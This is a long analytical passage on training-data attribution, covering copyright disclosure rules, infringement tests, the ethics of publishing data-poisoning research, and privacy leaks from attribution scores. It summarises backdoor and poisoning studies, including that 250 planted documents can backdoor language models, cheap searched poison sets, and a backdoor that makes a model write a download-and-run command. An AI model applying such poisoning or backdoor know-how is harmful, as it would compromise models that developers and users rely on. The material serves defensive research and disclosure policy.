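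Most claimants can't afford years of litigation to find out whether a developer used their work. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's template asks them to name the largest public datasets and, for text and images collected from the web, the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer. A national newspaper could probably find its website on such a list, but a photographer with a small site probably couldn't. Neither could tell from the list which of their works the developer used.

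California's training-data law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a general description of its datasets, including their sources or owners and whether they contain copyrighted material. Almost every large web dataset does, so an individual author learns very little from the copyright disclosure.

The European Parliament asked for much more in a resolution of 10 March 2026, including an itemised list of the copyrighted works used. An accurate list would settle the first of the four facts without a lawsuit. But the resolution is not law, and a developer that collected billions of web pages may not know who owns most of them.

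Neither the EU summary nor the California description has to include influence scores. This matters little to most claimants, because a reliable list of works would help them more than an unreliable ranking by influence.

### A counterfactual test for infringement

Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose a legal test based on influence, under which an output would infringe on a work if the model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. They have in mind outputs such as an imitation of the novelist Cormac McCarthy that repeats none of his sentences. Current law usually allows such an imitation, because copyright protects expression and not style.

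In their notation, C is the collection of training works, c is one of them, and g(C) is everything that a generator could produce from C. The outputs that infringe on c are then

**g(C) − g(C without c)**

where the minus sign means removing one set of outputs from the other. To see what this implies, suppose that each work is a point on a line and that the generator can produce anything between existing works. With works at 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10, it can produce everything from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it could reach only 9, so outputs above 9 infringe on that work. Outputs below 1 infringe on the work at 0 for the same reason, and everything from 1 to 9 is allowed.

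If someone adds a cover version at 9.9, only outputs above 9.9 still infringe on the work at 10. As with the 50 copies of a song, an owner loses protection when other people imitate the work. The work at 5 has no protection, because the generator could reach that point from its neighbours. In this simple model, the test would therefore allow an exact copy of the work at 5, so the test could supplement the similarity test but not safely replace it.

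Liang and Lu prove that the effect of a growing collection depends on how often creators produce extremely unusual works. If such works are rare enough, nearly all outputs eventually become permissible, since each has several possible sources. If creators keep producing works far from anything that came before, some outputs may always depend on a single work. The test would then protect pioneers much better than ordinary professionals, which lawmakers may or may not want.

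The proof assumes that adding a work never makes any output impossible. Real training can violate that assumption, as the two songs with the same opening showed. A language model also gives nearly every sentence some probability, so a court would have to ask how much less likely the output would have been without the work, rather than whether it would have been possible. The court would then have to choose a threshold.

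The threshold would be hard to set because small effects multiply. If a novel made each word of a 1,000-word story just 1% more likely, it would make the whole story about 21,000 times as likely. A threshold for the total effect would flag many long outputs that were only slightly influenced by any one book. Averaging the effect across words would avoid this but could miss a single copied line in a long text.

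A more basic objection is that the test would in practice protect style. Liang and Lu summarise the debate over whether the law should do that. Critics of current law say that style is often what buyers pay for, so a machine that imitates it can take an artist's customers without infringing. Defenders reply that exclusive rights over style would be hard to define and would stop other people from building on earlier work. The counterfactual test avoids having to define a style, but it requires an expensive and uncertain measurement.

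Mukherjee and Chang propose a test based on a model's ancestry. They worry about developers who train a new model on text written by an older one. If the older model learned from a pirated novel, a search of the new model's corpus would not find the novel, and attribution would identify the older model's text as the source. Under their rule, once a court had found the older model's training unlawful, it would presume that any model derived mainly from its outputs was also tainted. The developer could rebut this by proving that the new model had an independent and lawful source, or by rebuilding it.

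This presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company that has the records, and doesn't require anyone to measure influence. The usual objection is that it would discourage useful new models. Mukherjee and Chang try to address this by letting developers rebut the presumption. But the rule would not help an author if the court considered the first model's training lawful.

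## Publication: what to release and what to withhold

An expert who wants a court to accept influence scores has to cite published tests of the method, and an auditor tracing a backdoor needs the same research. Attackers can read it too, so researchers have to decide what to release. They can decide separately for each thing a project produces.

| What researchers release | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
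|---|---|---|
| A general attribution method | A rough way to rank possible poisons | A way to trace failures and check claims |
| An efficient library | Less programming | Less programming, and results that others can reproduce |
| Attack code | A working tool to adapt | A realistic test for defences |
| Poisoned data or models | Something to plant or pass on as it is | Ready-made test cases |
| Scores for a real corpus | A list of documents to copy, alter or collect | Evidence that outsiders can check |

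Attribution methods and libraries are the easiest to decide on. Koh and Liang published the influence formula and an attack based on it in the same 2017 paper, so it is too late to withhold the basic idea. In the fairest comparison, attribution added only about four percentage points to an attack, while defenders can run the same software on the real model and data. A much better method for choosing whole sets of examples could change that balance, so its developers should measure how much it helps attackers before they release it.

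Scores can be more sensitive than the software that computes them. For example, a public list of the words that Quirke and colleagues scored highest for a biosecurity test would show readers which text to collect. If the model and corpus are public, anyone can compute such a list, so withholding it only forces them to do the computation themselves. If the corpus is private, publishing the scores could also reveal some of its contents. Researchers can often support a finding by reporting the effect of removing a group of documents, without naming the documents.

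### Three releases and the reasons for them

Muhamed and colleagues released the code and settings for their learned search, along with the ordinary requests they used to build poisoned examples. They withheld the finished poison sets and the backdoored models. In one test, the backdoor made a model write a command that downloads and runs a program, so they used a reserved web address and never ran the command.

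They give three reasons for publishing. The first is that researchers often test defences against poisons chosen at random or by simple influence scores, which makes the defences look better than they are. This is a good reason, because searched sets succeeded about three times as often as untested random ones, so a filter that does well against the random sets could still fail against a careful attacker. The second is that companies offering fine-tuning need to know what an attack costs. That is true, but they could have published the cost without the code.

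Their last reason is that the work "measures realistic attacker capabilities rather than creating new ones". Their own results contradict this. The search clearly beat the alternatives with the same number of trial runs, and anyone who downloads the code can now use it.

Withholding the poison sets gives little protection, because someone with the code can rebuild one for $75 to $150. It also makes defenders pay the same amount, since they need strong poison sets to test a filter. The case for withholding the backdoored models is better. A defender who has a poison set can train a small test model in about three minutes, while a public copy of a backdoored model could end up in someone's product.

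Rosser and colleagues released the code for Infusion. They argue that the risk of misuse is limited for now because an attacker needs "substantial computational resources" and a proxy model whose weights they can inspect. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and Rosser and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that attackers could use public models to compute edits that also affect private ones. Their most successful experiment, on small photographs, doesn't take much computing power. Computing power would be a serious obstacle to attacking large language models, but the attack hasn't yet worked on them.

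A better argument for releasing the attack is that it is weak. Its effect faded with longer retraining, and it rarely changed a language model's predictions. This argument fails if someone strengthens the attack, which the public code makes easier. Rosser and colleagues also hope to help developers who filter training data. They suggest several defences, such as looking for examples with unusual influence, but test none of them.

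Wang and colleagues released code that a data supplier could use to inflate its payments. They say their findings show the need for more robust attribution, but the main text gives no separate reason for releasing the code. They could have made a good case for it. Their paper appeared in 2024, before STIM announced its licence, so buyers had a chance to guard against the attack in their contracts. Withholding the code would also have achieved little, because the attack that needs the least access relies on existing tools for fooling classifiers.

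All three papers cite better defences as a benefit of their work, but none tests its attack against an active defence. Other researchers can provide that benefit later, as Hammoudeh and Lowd did when they tested their tracing method on published attacks.

### The finding that 250 documents are enough

Sometimes the sensitive part of a paper is a fact that its authors can't withhold if they publish at all. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reported how many documents an attacker needs to poison a language model during pretraining. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

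Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In their attack, someone plants a fixed number of documents in the training data to make the model produce gibberish when its input contains a trigger. They found that 250 documents were enough for every size of model, while 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

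They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

This helps attackers, because a larger corpus gives them more places to plant documents while the number they need stays about the same. Souly and colleagues still judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks. They point out that the attacks already existed and that they released no code or data. They also had not shown that a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. The AI Security Institute says it published *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* to raise awareness and encourage others to protect their models.

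Anthropic makes a fuller case for publishing in its announcement, where it calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps only if developers look, and a developer who assumed that an attack on a large model took 155,000 documents might reasonably have ignored a few hundred strange ones. The best argument for publishing is that it corrects this assumption.

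Developers can also use the finding to work out how good their filters must be. If 250 documents must get through for an attack to work, and a filter removes 90% of the planted documents, the attacker has to plant 2,500, which is still not many. The developer therefore needs a filter that misses very little, or a way to find backdoors after training.

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any document into the training data, rather than the exact number needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could just make it longer. The study gives some reason to doubt that a longer page would be enough. When a large share of each training batch was poisoned, the attack took more poisoned examples in total to work, perhaps because the poison has to appear in enough separate updates. One long page might therefore work less well than 250 short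 ones, depending on how the developer splits and shuffles it.

Withholding the code made little difference in this case, because the documents are simple to make and Anthropic describes how the researchers made them. The main risk was that the result would encourage people to try.

### Why software disclosure is a poor model

In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the vendor privately, allows time for a patch, often 90 days, and then publishes. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules* quotes similar advice to weigh the risk of misuse, leave out identifying details and time the disclosure to fit the patch.

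Someone who discovers a new way to poison models can't report it to a single vendor and wait for a patch, because the weakness comes from training on data that strangers can change. Every developer who trains on such data would have to improve how it collects data, filters it and tests the finished model. These improvements would protect only future models. A model that has learned a backdoor may keep it until someone retrains it, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

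A poisoning method is in one way less dangerous to publish than a software flaw, which puts every unpatched copy at risk the same day. A new poisoning method doesn't threaten a model that has finished training, unless someone fine-tunes it on new data. The attacker has to plant the data and wait for the next training run, which gives developers some time to prepare. Having a defence available to them matters more than a 90-day delay before publication.

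The software procedure works better when a discovery is specific. If a researcher finds planted documents in a public dataset, the dataset's host can remove them and warn the developers who used it. But the channels for reporting such discoveries are poor. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that eight coordinate with other organisations and only three accept anonymous reports. Someone whose discovery affects several developers may have to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues built a system that can send one report to several developers and incident databases. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would let developers subscribe to reports about a particular model. For poisoned data, developers would also need to subscribe to reports about particular datasets.

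Conference rules leave a similar gap. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors in its code of ethics to release high-risk models with safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct. It also asks authors who expose a vulnerability in a system to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. The first rule would cover a backdoored model. But attack code isn't a model, and a general attack has no system owner to notify, so neither rule clearly applies to code like that for Infusion or the learned search.

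Ethics review has limited power to fill the gap. According to NeurIPS (2026), ethics reviewers mainly see papers that the programme committee has flagged, and acceptance depends only on the main reviews. By then, many authors have already put their paper and code online.

### The case for withholding more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn AI researchers against borrowing their conclusions about publication from computer security. They accept that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, but argue that we can't assume the same of AI research. The effect of publishing depends partly on whether attackers would have found the knowledge anyway and are able to use it, and on whether defenders can find an effective solution and get people to adopt it.

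By this standard, the learned search is the hardest of the three releases to justify. It works well, it costs little to run, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test it against active defences. Infusion is easier to justify because it is weak, and so is the payment attack, because buyers can change their contracts.

Researchers have a personal interest in releasing their work, since publications and widely used code help their careers. If they misjudge the risk of misuse, they can't take released code back.

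The decision to withhold a method should depend more on how soon attackers would discover it themselves, and what defenders could do in the meantime, than on the common objection that another team would soon publish the same thing. That objection may hold for any one paper, but it is a poor guide for the whole field because a shared rule would also apply to the other team.

### Choosing what to release

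Full release is the right choice for most attribution methods and libraries, and for attacks that are weak or easy to rebuild from a description. Other researchers need the code to check the results, which is especially important for attribution because a method's accuracy varies so much from test to test.

Publishing nothing would often leave defenders worse off. If Souly and colleagues had kept their result private, most developers might still believe that a huge corpus protects them, while an attacker could find out that it doesn't with a few experiments. But there is a good case for never publishing some items, such as poisoned training data designed for a product in use or a list of the documents that most improve a dangerous ability.

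Staged release is a compromise between releasing a tool and withholding it. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months while watching for misuse. The same year, the researchers who built Grover, a generator of fake news, argued for releasing it because it was also the best tool for detecting its own output. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss both cases. Grover's defensive value depended on websites using it as a detector, and delaying a release likewise helps only if someone works on defences in the meantime.

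For a strong poisoning attack, researchers could publish the finding first and give the code only to teams that work on defences. They could then release the code to everyone once a defence exists or, since there may never be a good one, once a fixed date arrives. The delay may not hold attackers back for long, because a good programmer or an AI coding agent can often rebuild a method from a detailed paper.

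Withholding particular files is easy to combine with any of these plans, and its value depends on how hard the files are to rebuild. Rebuilding one of Muhamed and colleagues' poison sets takes little effort, but rebuilding a large model poisoned during pretraining takes far more. With the learned search, it would probably have been better to publish the results and share the code and finished poison sets with defence researchers first. This might have delayed a determined attacker by only a few weeks, but defenders could have started testing their filters without having to rebuild the attack.

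## Access and tool design: who may query and what they see

A developer can publish its attribution software and still keep the model's weights, the training data and the scores private. The developer then decides who may run the software on the real model and how much of the result they see.

### Four arrangements

| Who may query | What they can establish | What an impostor could learn | Who pays |
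|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Anything the methods can show, with retraining to check it | The corpus, the weights and exact scores | The developer |
| Accredited auditors in a secure environment | Which documents probably caused a failure | Exact scores, and any documents they can note down | The developer for the machines, and whoever hires the auditors for their time |
| Claimants, about their own works | Whether a work is in the corpus, and its estimated influence | Whether someone else's work is there, or whether their own planted documents are working | The developer, and claimants who have to prove ownership |
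| The public | Which sources seem to lie behind an output | Whatever they can piece together from many queries | The developer, or users through the price |

Keeping attribution inside the company reveals the least to attackers, as long as no employee or intruder misuses it, but nobody outside can then check what the company reports. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (Cheng, Bae and colleagues, 2024) estimates that storing a compressed gradient for each of 60 billion training sequences would take about a petabyte, and that computing the gradients would take roughly as much compute as one pass of training. A large developer has the resources to do this, and would also have to do most of it before giving outsiders access.

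Cheng and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to let qualified auditors run attribution queries. An auditor could then start from a bad output instead of reading the whole dataset. A secure room like the one OpenAI set up for lawyers representing the authors who sued it prevents bulk copying, but an impostor could still write down the names of 100 documents. That may be enough for an attack, since Infusion altered only 100 images. The developer's main protection is therefore to check carefully who the auditors are. A regulator should probably choose them and charge the developer for their work, because auditors hired by the developer have a reason to be lenient.

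Letting claimants query only works they can prove they own would not stop poisoners, because poisoners own the documents they plant. They could use the tool to learn which documents got past the developer's filters and which ones affect the target behaviour, then improve the next batch. A yes-or-no answer about whether a work is in the corpus reveals less than an attribution score, and it is what most copyright claimants need.

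A public tool has the same problem on a larger scale. OLMoTrace, the public search tool for OLMo's training data, avoids some of this problem because the tool only matches text and the corpus is already open.

### How a score reveals other people's data

A training example's score depends on the rest of the training data, so it can reveal facts about examples that belong to someone else. In the least-squares example, suppose the owner of (2,3) is allowed to see only an estimate of how much removing that point would change θ. If (1,1) and (1,2) are both in the data, the fitted line passes through (2,3) and the estimate is 0.

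If (1,2) is not in the data, the best θ is 7/5 = 1.4, and the model predicts 2.8 at x = 2. The gradient of the loss at (2,3) is then −2 × (3 − 2.8) = −0.4, and the average curvature is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Adding weight to (2,3) therefore raises θ at a rate of 0.4/2.5 = 0.16. Removing it from the two-point dataset would change θ by an estimated −0.16/2 = −0.08. If the owner of (2,3) knows about (1,1), they can therefore tell from their own score whether (1,2) is in the data. If each point were a patient with a certain illness, the owner could learn someone else's diagnosis this way.

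In *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of membership inference on a method that values data by its usefulness to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new example from the K most similar training examples. They imagine a marketplace where patients sell their medical records and each patient learns what their own record is worth.

The attacker submits a copy of the target's record and checks the value the copy receives. If the target's record is already in the dataset, the copy is a duplicate and tends to receive a lower value. To judge what counts as low, the attacker builds 32 practice datasets from similar data, computes the copy's value in each one with and without the target's record, and checks which group of values the actual value fits better.

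Across nine datasets and eight values of K, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.77. It averaged 0.58, so most of these scores leaked little. Wang, Zhu and colleagues present the attack as a proof of concept and expect that others could improve it.

A newer study, *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026), found much larger leaks. It considers an organisation that uses private images only to choose similar public ones, then trains a model on the public ones. A hospital might do this believing that the model can't reveal scans it wasn't trained on. The attacker knows the public pool and the selection method, and wants to find out which of a set of candidate images the organisation used to guide the selection.

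One common selection method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. An attack using only the list of chosen public images, without their scores, recovered every private image that was the closest match for at least one public image. The other private images had no effect on the selection and stayed hidden. They made up 98% of one medical dataset but only 34% of a set of ordinary photographs.

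The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker could only query the finished model and had planted a few marked images in the public pool. In the best case, with 100 private satellite images, the attack identified 21% of the images the organisation had used and wrongly flagged 1% of the unused ones. To save computing, the researchers trained models only when confirming that the marks were detectable. In the other tests, they checked whether the method selected the marked images.

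TRAK's selection score is an average over all the private images, which should make each one harder to detect. In one test, the attack on TRAK scores did no better than guessing. But in another test, with 1,000 private images and no added protection, an attack identified all the images used, with 1% false alarms, so developers shouldn't rely on averaging to protect private data.

Attackers could also use a published ranking to choose which records to target. In *SHAPR*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021) found on ten datasets that a record's Shapley value helps predict how easily an attacker can detect from the model's outputs that the record was used in training. *WaKA* (2024) describes one method that can be used for both data valuation and membership inference. Wahdany and colleagues found that after the most exposed records were removed, others became exposed, so removal isn't a reliable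 remedy.

### What noise can protect

The standard way to limit these leaks is differential privacy, which adds enough randomness that including or leaving out one record hardly changes the chance of any answer:

**P(answer with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(answer without the record) + δ**

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. If we ignore δ, one record can make an answer at most 11% more likely at ε = 0.1. At ε = 10, it can make the answer up to 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee.

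Differential privacy hides how much any one record matters, which is what attribution measures. Suppose the least-squares tool adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to each estimate. The owner of (2,3) can no longer confidently tell 0 from −0.08, but the owner of (1,2), whose own estimate is −0.083, also learns almost nothing.

The conflict is worse in neural networks. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) reports influence scores for 100 training images in a small digit classifier. Most scores were around 0.00001 in magnitude, but a few were around 10. The noise has to be large enough to hide the most influential record anyone could add, so it overwhelms the scores of ordinary records. Even with gradient sizes capped, the required noise was larger than the average score.

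Noise also protects less if the tool draws it afresh for each query. Someone who sends the least-squares tool the same query 100 times and averages the answers reduces the noise from 0.08 to 0.008, and can then easily tell the two cases apart. The tool should therefore add the noise once and reuse it.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues built a private valuation method on this principle. Their classifier uses all training examples within a fixed distance of a new one, instead of the K nearest. A record's value depends on only three counts: the size of the dataset, the number of neighbours and the number of neighbours with the right label. One person's record can change each count by at most one, so a little noise can hide its effect. Everyone's value comes from the same noisy counts, so owners learn nothing extra by comparing their values.

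With the noise, the membership attack did about as well as guessing. Without it, the attack's AUC reached 0.80 in one setting, so the protection comes from the noise, not the new classifier. The noisy values could still pick out mislabelled examples, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.93 on three datasets at ε = 0.1. Adding noise directly to the original method reduced its AUC to about 0.5, or to between 0.69 and 0.88 with a much slower version. But the new method measures whether a record is good data for a simple classifier, and can't explain a language model's answer.

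Noise also stopped the attacks in *Curation Leaks*. At ε = 10, the share of private images identified fell from 98% to 1.1% for the similarity method and from 100% to 1.7% for TRAK, at a false-positive rate of 1% throughout. A better attack might still succeed, because the formal guarantee at this ε is weak. Wahdany and colleagues leave open how much the noise harms the selection.

Developers also have to match the privacy guarantee to what they release. Fu and colleagues point out that a tool that shows owners only their own scores needs to hide only other people's records, and that a guarantee designed for this generally doesn't cover publishing all the scores. Federated learning needs its own guarantee. *FedAttr* (2026) estimates which participants trained on watermarked data and proves a limit on how much information each release can leak.

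### Does disclosing the corpus help poisoners?

Infusion is weak evidence that a developer would help poisoners by publishing its training data, because the attacker needs only a proxy model and a representative sample of the data. Anyone can get both from an open project such as OLMo. Rosser and colleagues didn't compare an attacker who has the exact corpus with one who has only a sample, so nobody knows how much publishing the corpus would help. Simpler attacks need even less information. For example, Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack used 250 documents and required no calculation based on the rest of the corpus.

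An exact list of web pages would help an attacker decide where to plant documents, because it would show which sites the developer collects from and which pages pass its filters. This matters if the developer plans to return to the same sites. The developer can lower the risk by keeping the copies it has already checked, so that later edits to a page don't enter the next model unnoticed. Publishing the filter's scores is riskier, because an attacker could imitate the pages that score well. Wahdany and colleagues note that some dataset publishers already release such scores.

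Disclosure also lets outsiders search for planted documents and warn the developer. For public web pages, the risk of poisoning is therefore a poor reason to keep the list secret. Developers have much better reasons to withhold private conversations or licensed books.

### What outsiders can do without full access

Outsiders who can't inspect a model have to rely on a proxy. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the proxy has to resemble the real model. They trained each proxy on the same data as the target model, computed TRAK scores on the proxy, and used them to predict the behaviour of 50 copies of the target retrained on random parts of the data. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual behaviour.

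| Target model | Proxy | Proxy's size relative to target | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (photographs) | Same design | 100% | 0.32 |
| | Smaller ResNet-9 | 25% | 0.28 |
| | ResNet-18 | 231% | 0.10 |
| | Simple convolutional network | 6% | 0.14 |
| Music Transformer | Same design, 6 layers | 100% | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 52% | 0.45 |
| | 9 layers | 149% | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design | 100% | 0.17 |
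| | DistilGPT2 | 66% | 0.16 |
| | Tiny GPT-2 | 3% | 0.10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a proxy works if it belongs to the same design family as the target. Their own figures suggest that family is a rough guide. ResNet-18 and ResNet-9 are both residual networks, yet ResNet-18 was a worse proxy for ResNet-9 than a simple convolutional network a fraction of its size. For GPT-2, DistilGPT2 did almost as well as a proxy with exactly the right design, but even that proxy reached only 0.17.

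Being able to query the target barely helped. The researchers trained a second set of proxies to imitate the target's outputs, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.03. TRAK uses gradients, which can be very different even when two models give similar answers.

These results are strong evidence that auditors need more than black-box access. An auditor who can only query a model can document its failures and sometimes extract memorised text, but can't compute its gradients and may have to guess its design. The experiments also gave the outsider the complete training set, which most developers of large commercial models keep private. Without it, an outsider has no training examples to score and must fall back on membership inference.

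Access to the final weights helps a lot, because the auditor can then run EK-FAC or TRAK on the model that failed. But trajectory methods also need checkpoints, and attribution scores are hard to check. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the usual retraining test measures how well scores predict the behavior of models trained in the same way, and a method could pass it without explaining the model under investigation. Auditors should therefore ask for checkpoints and the training recipe as well as the weights.

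Restricting access to the real model and data hinders an honest auditor more than a poisoner, because the auditor has to explain one particular failure, while the poisoner can make do with rough scores from a proxy. Zhang and colleagues found that scores from GPT-2 before fine-tuning predicted the results of fine-tuning slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model, with a correlation of 0.18 versus 0.16. Someone who knows which public model a company plans to fine-tune could therefore score possible poisons in advance.

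### What the tool should show

*Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) describes training-data attribution as a field that concentrates on technical solutions "without a deep understanding of user needs". The designer of an attribution tool has at least six choices to make.

| Design choice | Effect on an attacker | Cost to an honest auditor |
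|---|---|---|
| Ranks instead of exact scores | Hides the size of each effect | Can't tell a large effect from a trivial one |
| Sources instead of documents | Hides which documents matter | Can't find or remove particular documents |
| Added noise | Hides whether a given record is in the data | Loses the effects of most ordinary documents |
| Query limits | Slows down repeated tests | Can investigate fewer failures |
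| Logs | Makes misuse easier to detect | May reveal what the auditor suspects |
| Uncertainty shown with each result | Little, though it may point to the most reliable scores | Extra computing |

Showing users ranks instead of exact scores protects less than it seems to. One of the attacks in *Curation Leaks* needed only a list of the selected images, and a poisoner mainly wants to know which examples rank highest. Hiding the scores hinders an auditor more than an attacker, because the cut-off in GAS, for example, depends on their exact values.

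A tool that shows sources, such as books or websites, suits copyright claimants, who often own everything from one source. It can also deal with duplicates if it scores each source as a group. But a poisoner can spread 250 documents over 250 websites, and perhaps none of those sites would stand out. Some websites have only one page, so naming the source also identifies the document. A public tool could leave out sources below a minimum size, while an auditor would need to see them all.

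Noisy scores are acceptable for claimants and users of a public tool, who can manage with approximate answers. An auditor tracing a backdoor needs exact scores. Auditors could see these under a duty of confidentiality and add noise only to the figures they publish.

Query limits hinder a poisoner with one target less than an auditor with many failures to explain. An auditor using Δ-Influence needs several sets of scores for even a single failure. Limits are more useful against membership inference, which can combine the answers to many queries, but only if users can't evade them by opening several accounts.

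Logging queries doesn't make an auditor's results less accurate, and the logs could reveal someone who keeps testing slight variations of the same text. But a developer who can read the log learns what the auditor suspects, and could fix that one problem before the audit is over. An independent body could hold the log and open it only if there were signs of misuse.

Of the six, showing the uncertainty in scores has the best balance of benefit and risk. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work that treats a score as a random variable, because training the same model again would give a somewhat different score. A tool could compute scores on several training runs and report how often a document stays in the top ten. Some documents near the cut-off would probably drop out, since two runs of the same model ranked the examples somewhat differently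 in Paulo and colleagues' study.

Repeating the training is practical for fine-tuning but not for a large pretrained model. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that a score is right, because a method can make the same mistake every time. The tool should therefore also report how well its method did in retraining tests on similar questions, or state that no such tests exist.

### Why laboratories may keep attribution private

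Cheng and colleagues give four reasons why AI laboratories don't publish their training data. Choosing good data gives a laboratory an advantage over its competitors, some data is under licences that forbid sharing, some contains personal information, and disclosure exposes the laboratory to lawsuits. They don't list the risk of poisoning. A public attribution tool that returned training examples would raise the same four problems.

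Many of the tool's benefits to the public would be drawbacks for the laboratory, such as helping copyright owners find their works and making it easier to hold the laboratory to account for bad data. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues expected most laboratories to use attribution privately to improve their models, with perhaps a few offering it to the public as a selling point. They thought governments were very unlikely to require public access, partly because the US government would not want to help Chinese competitors.

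A laboratory could offer a limited tool that shows results only from data it is free to share, such as Wikipedia, or one that names each source without showing its text. The first option could badly mislead users. Suppose the three most influential documents for an answer have scores of 9, 8 and 2, and the laboratory hides the first two because they are licensed books. The user sees a Wikipedia article with a score of 2 at the top of the list and may conclude that the answer came from it. The tool should at least show that it has left out higher-scoring documents.

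OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025) proposes changing the models instead. Ordinary training mixes data from many sources in the same weights. The paper compares this to addition, where someone who sees only the total 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. Under the proposal, called attribution-based control, a model would keep general skills such as grammar in shared weights and look up particular facts in separate sources. Owners would decide which predictions their data may support, and users would choose which sources to rely on. Encryption and secure hardware would keep the model's operator from copying the data.

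For facts that the model looks up, attribution would then be a record of the sources it used rather than an estimate. The laboratory also wouldn't have to hold the data, which would remove some of its reasons for secrecy. OpenMined points to RETRO, a model that looks up text in a database and matched GPT-3 with about a twenty-fifth of the parameters.

The title claims more than the evidence supports. The paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that networks can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source, that they can divide the specific part by source, and that they can recombine the parts efficiently. It also reports that differential privacy reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.3% to 90% in one study, though another method lost less than one percentage point.

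Attribution-based control wouldn't help with models that laboratories have already trained. It would also give poisoners a new opportunity, because the owner of a source could change its content after passing an inspection. But a user who noticed bad answers could see which source they came from and stop using that source, without waiting for anyone to retrain the model.
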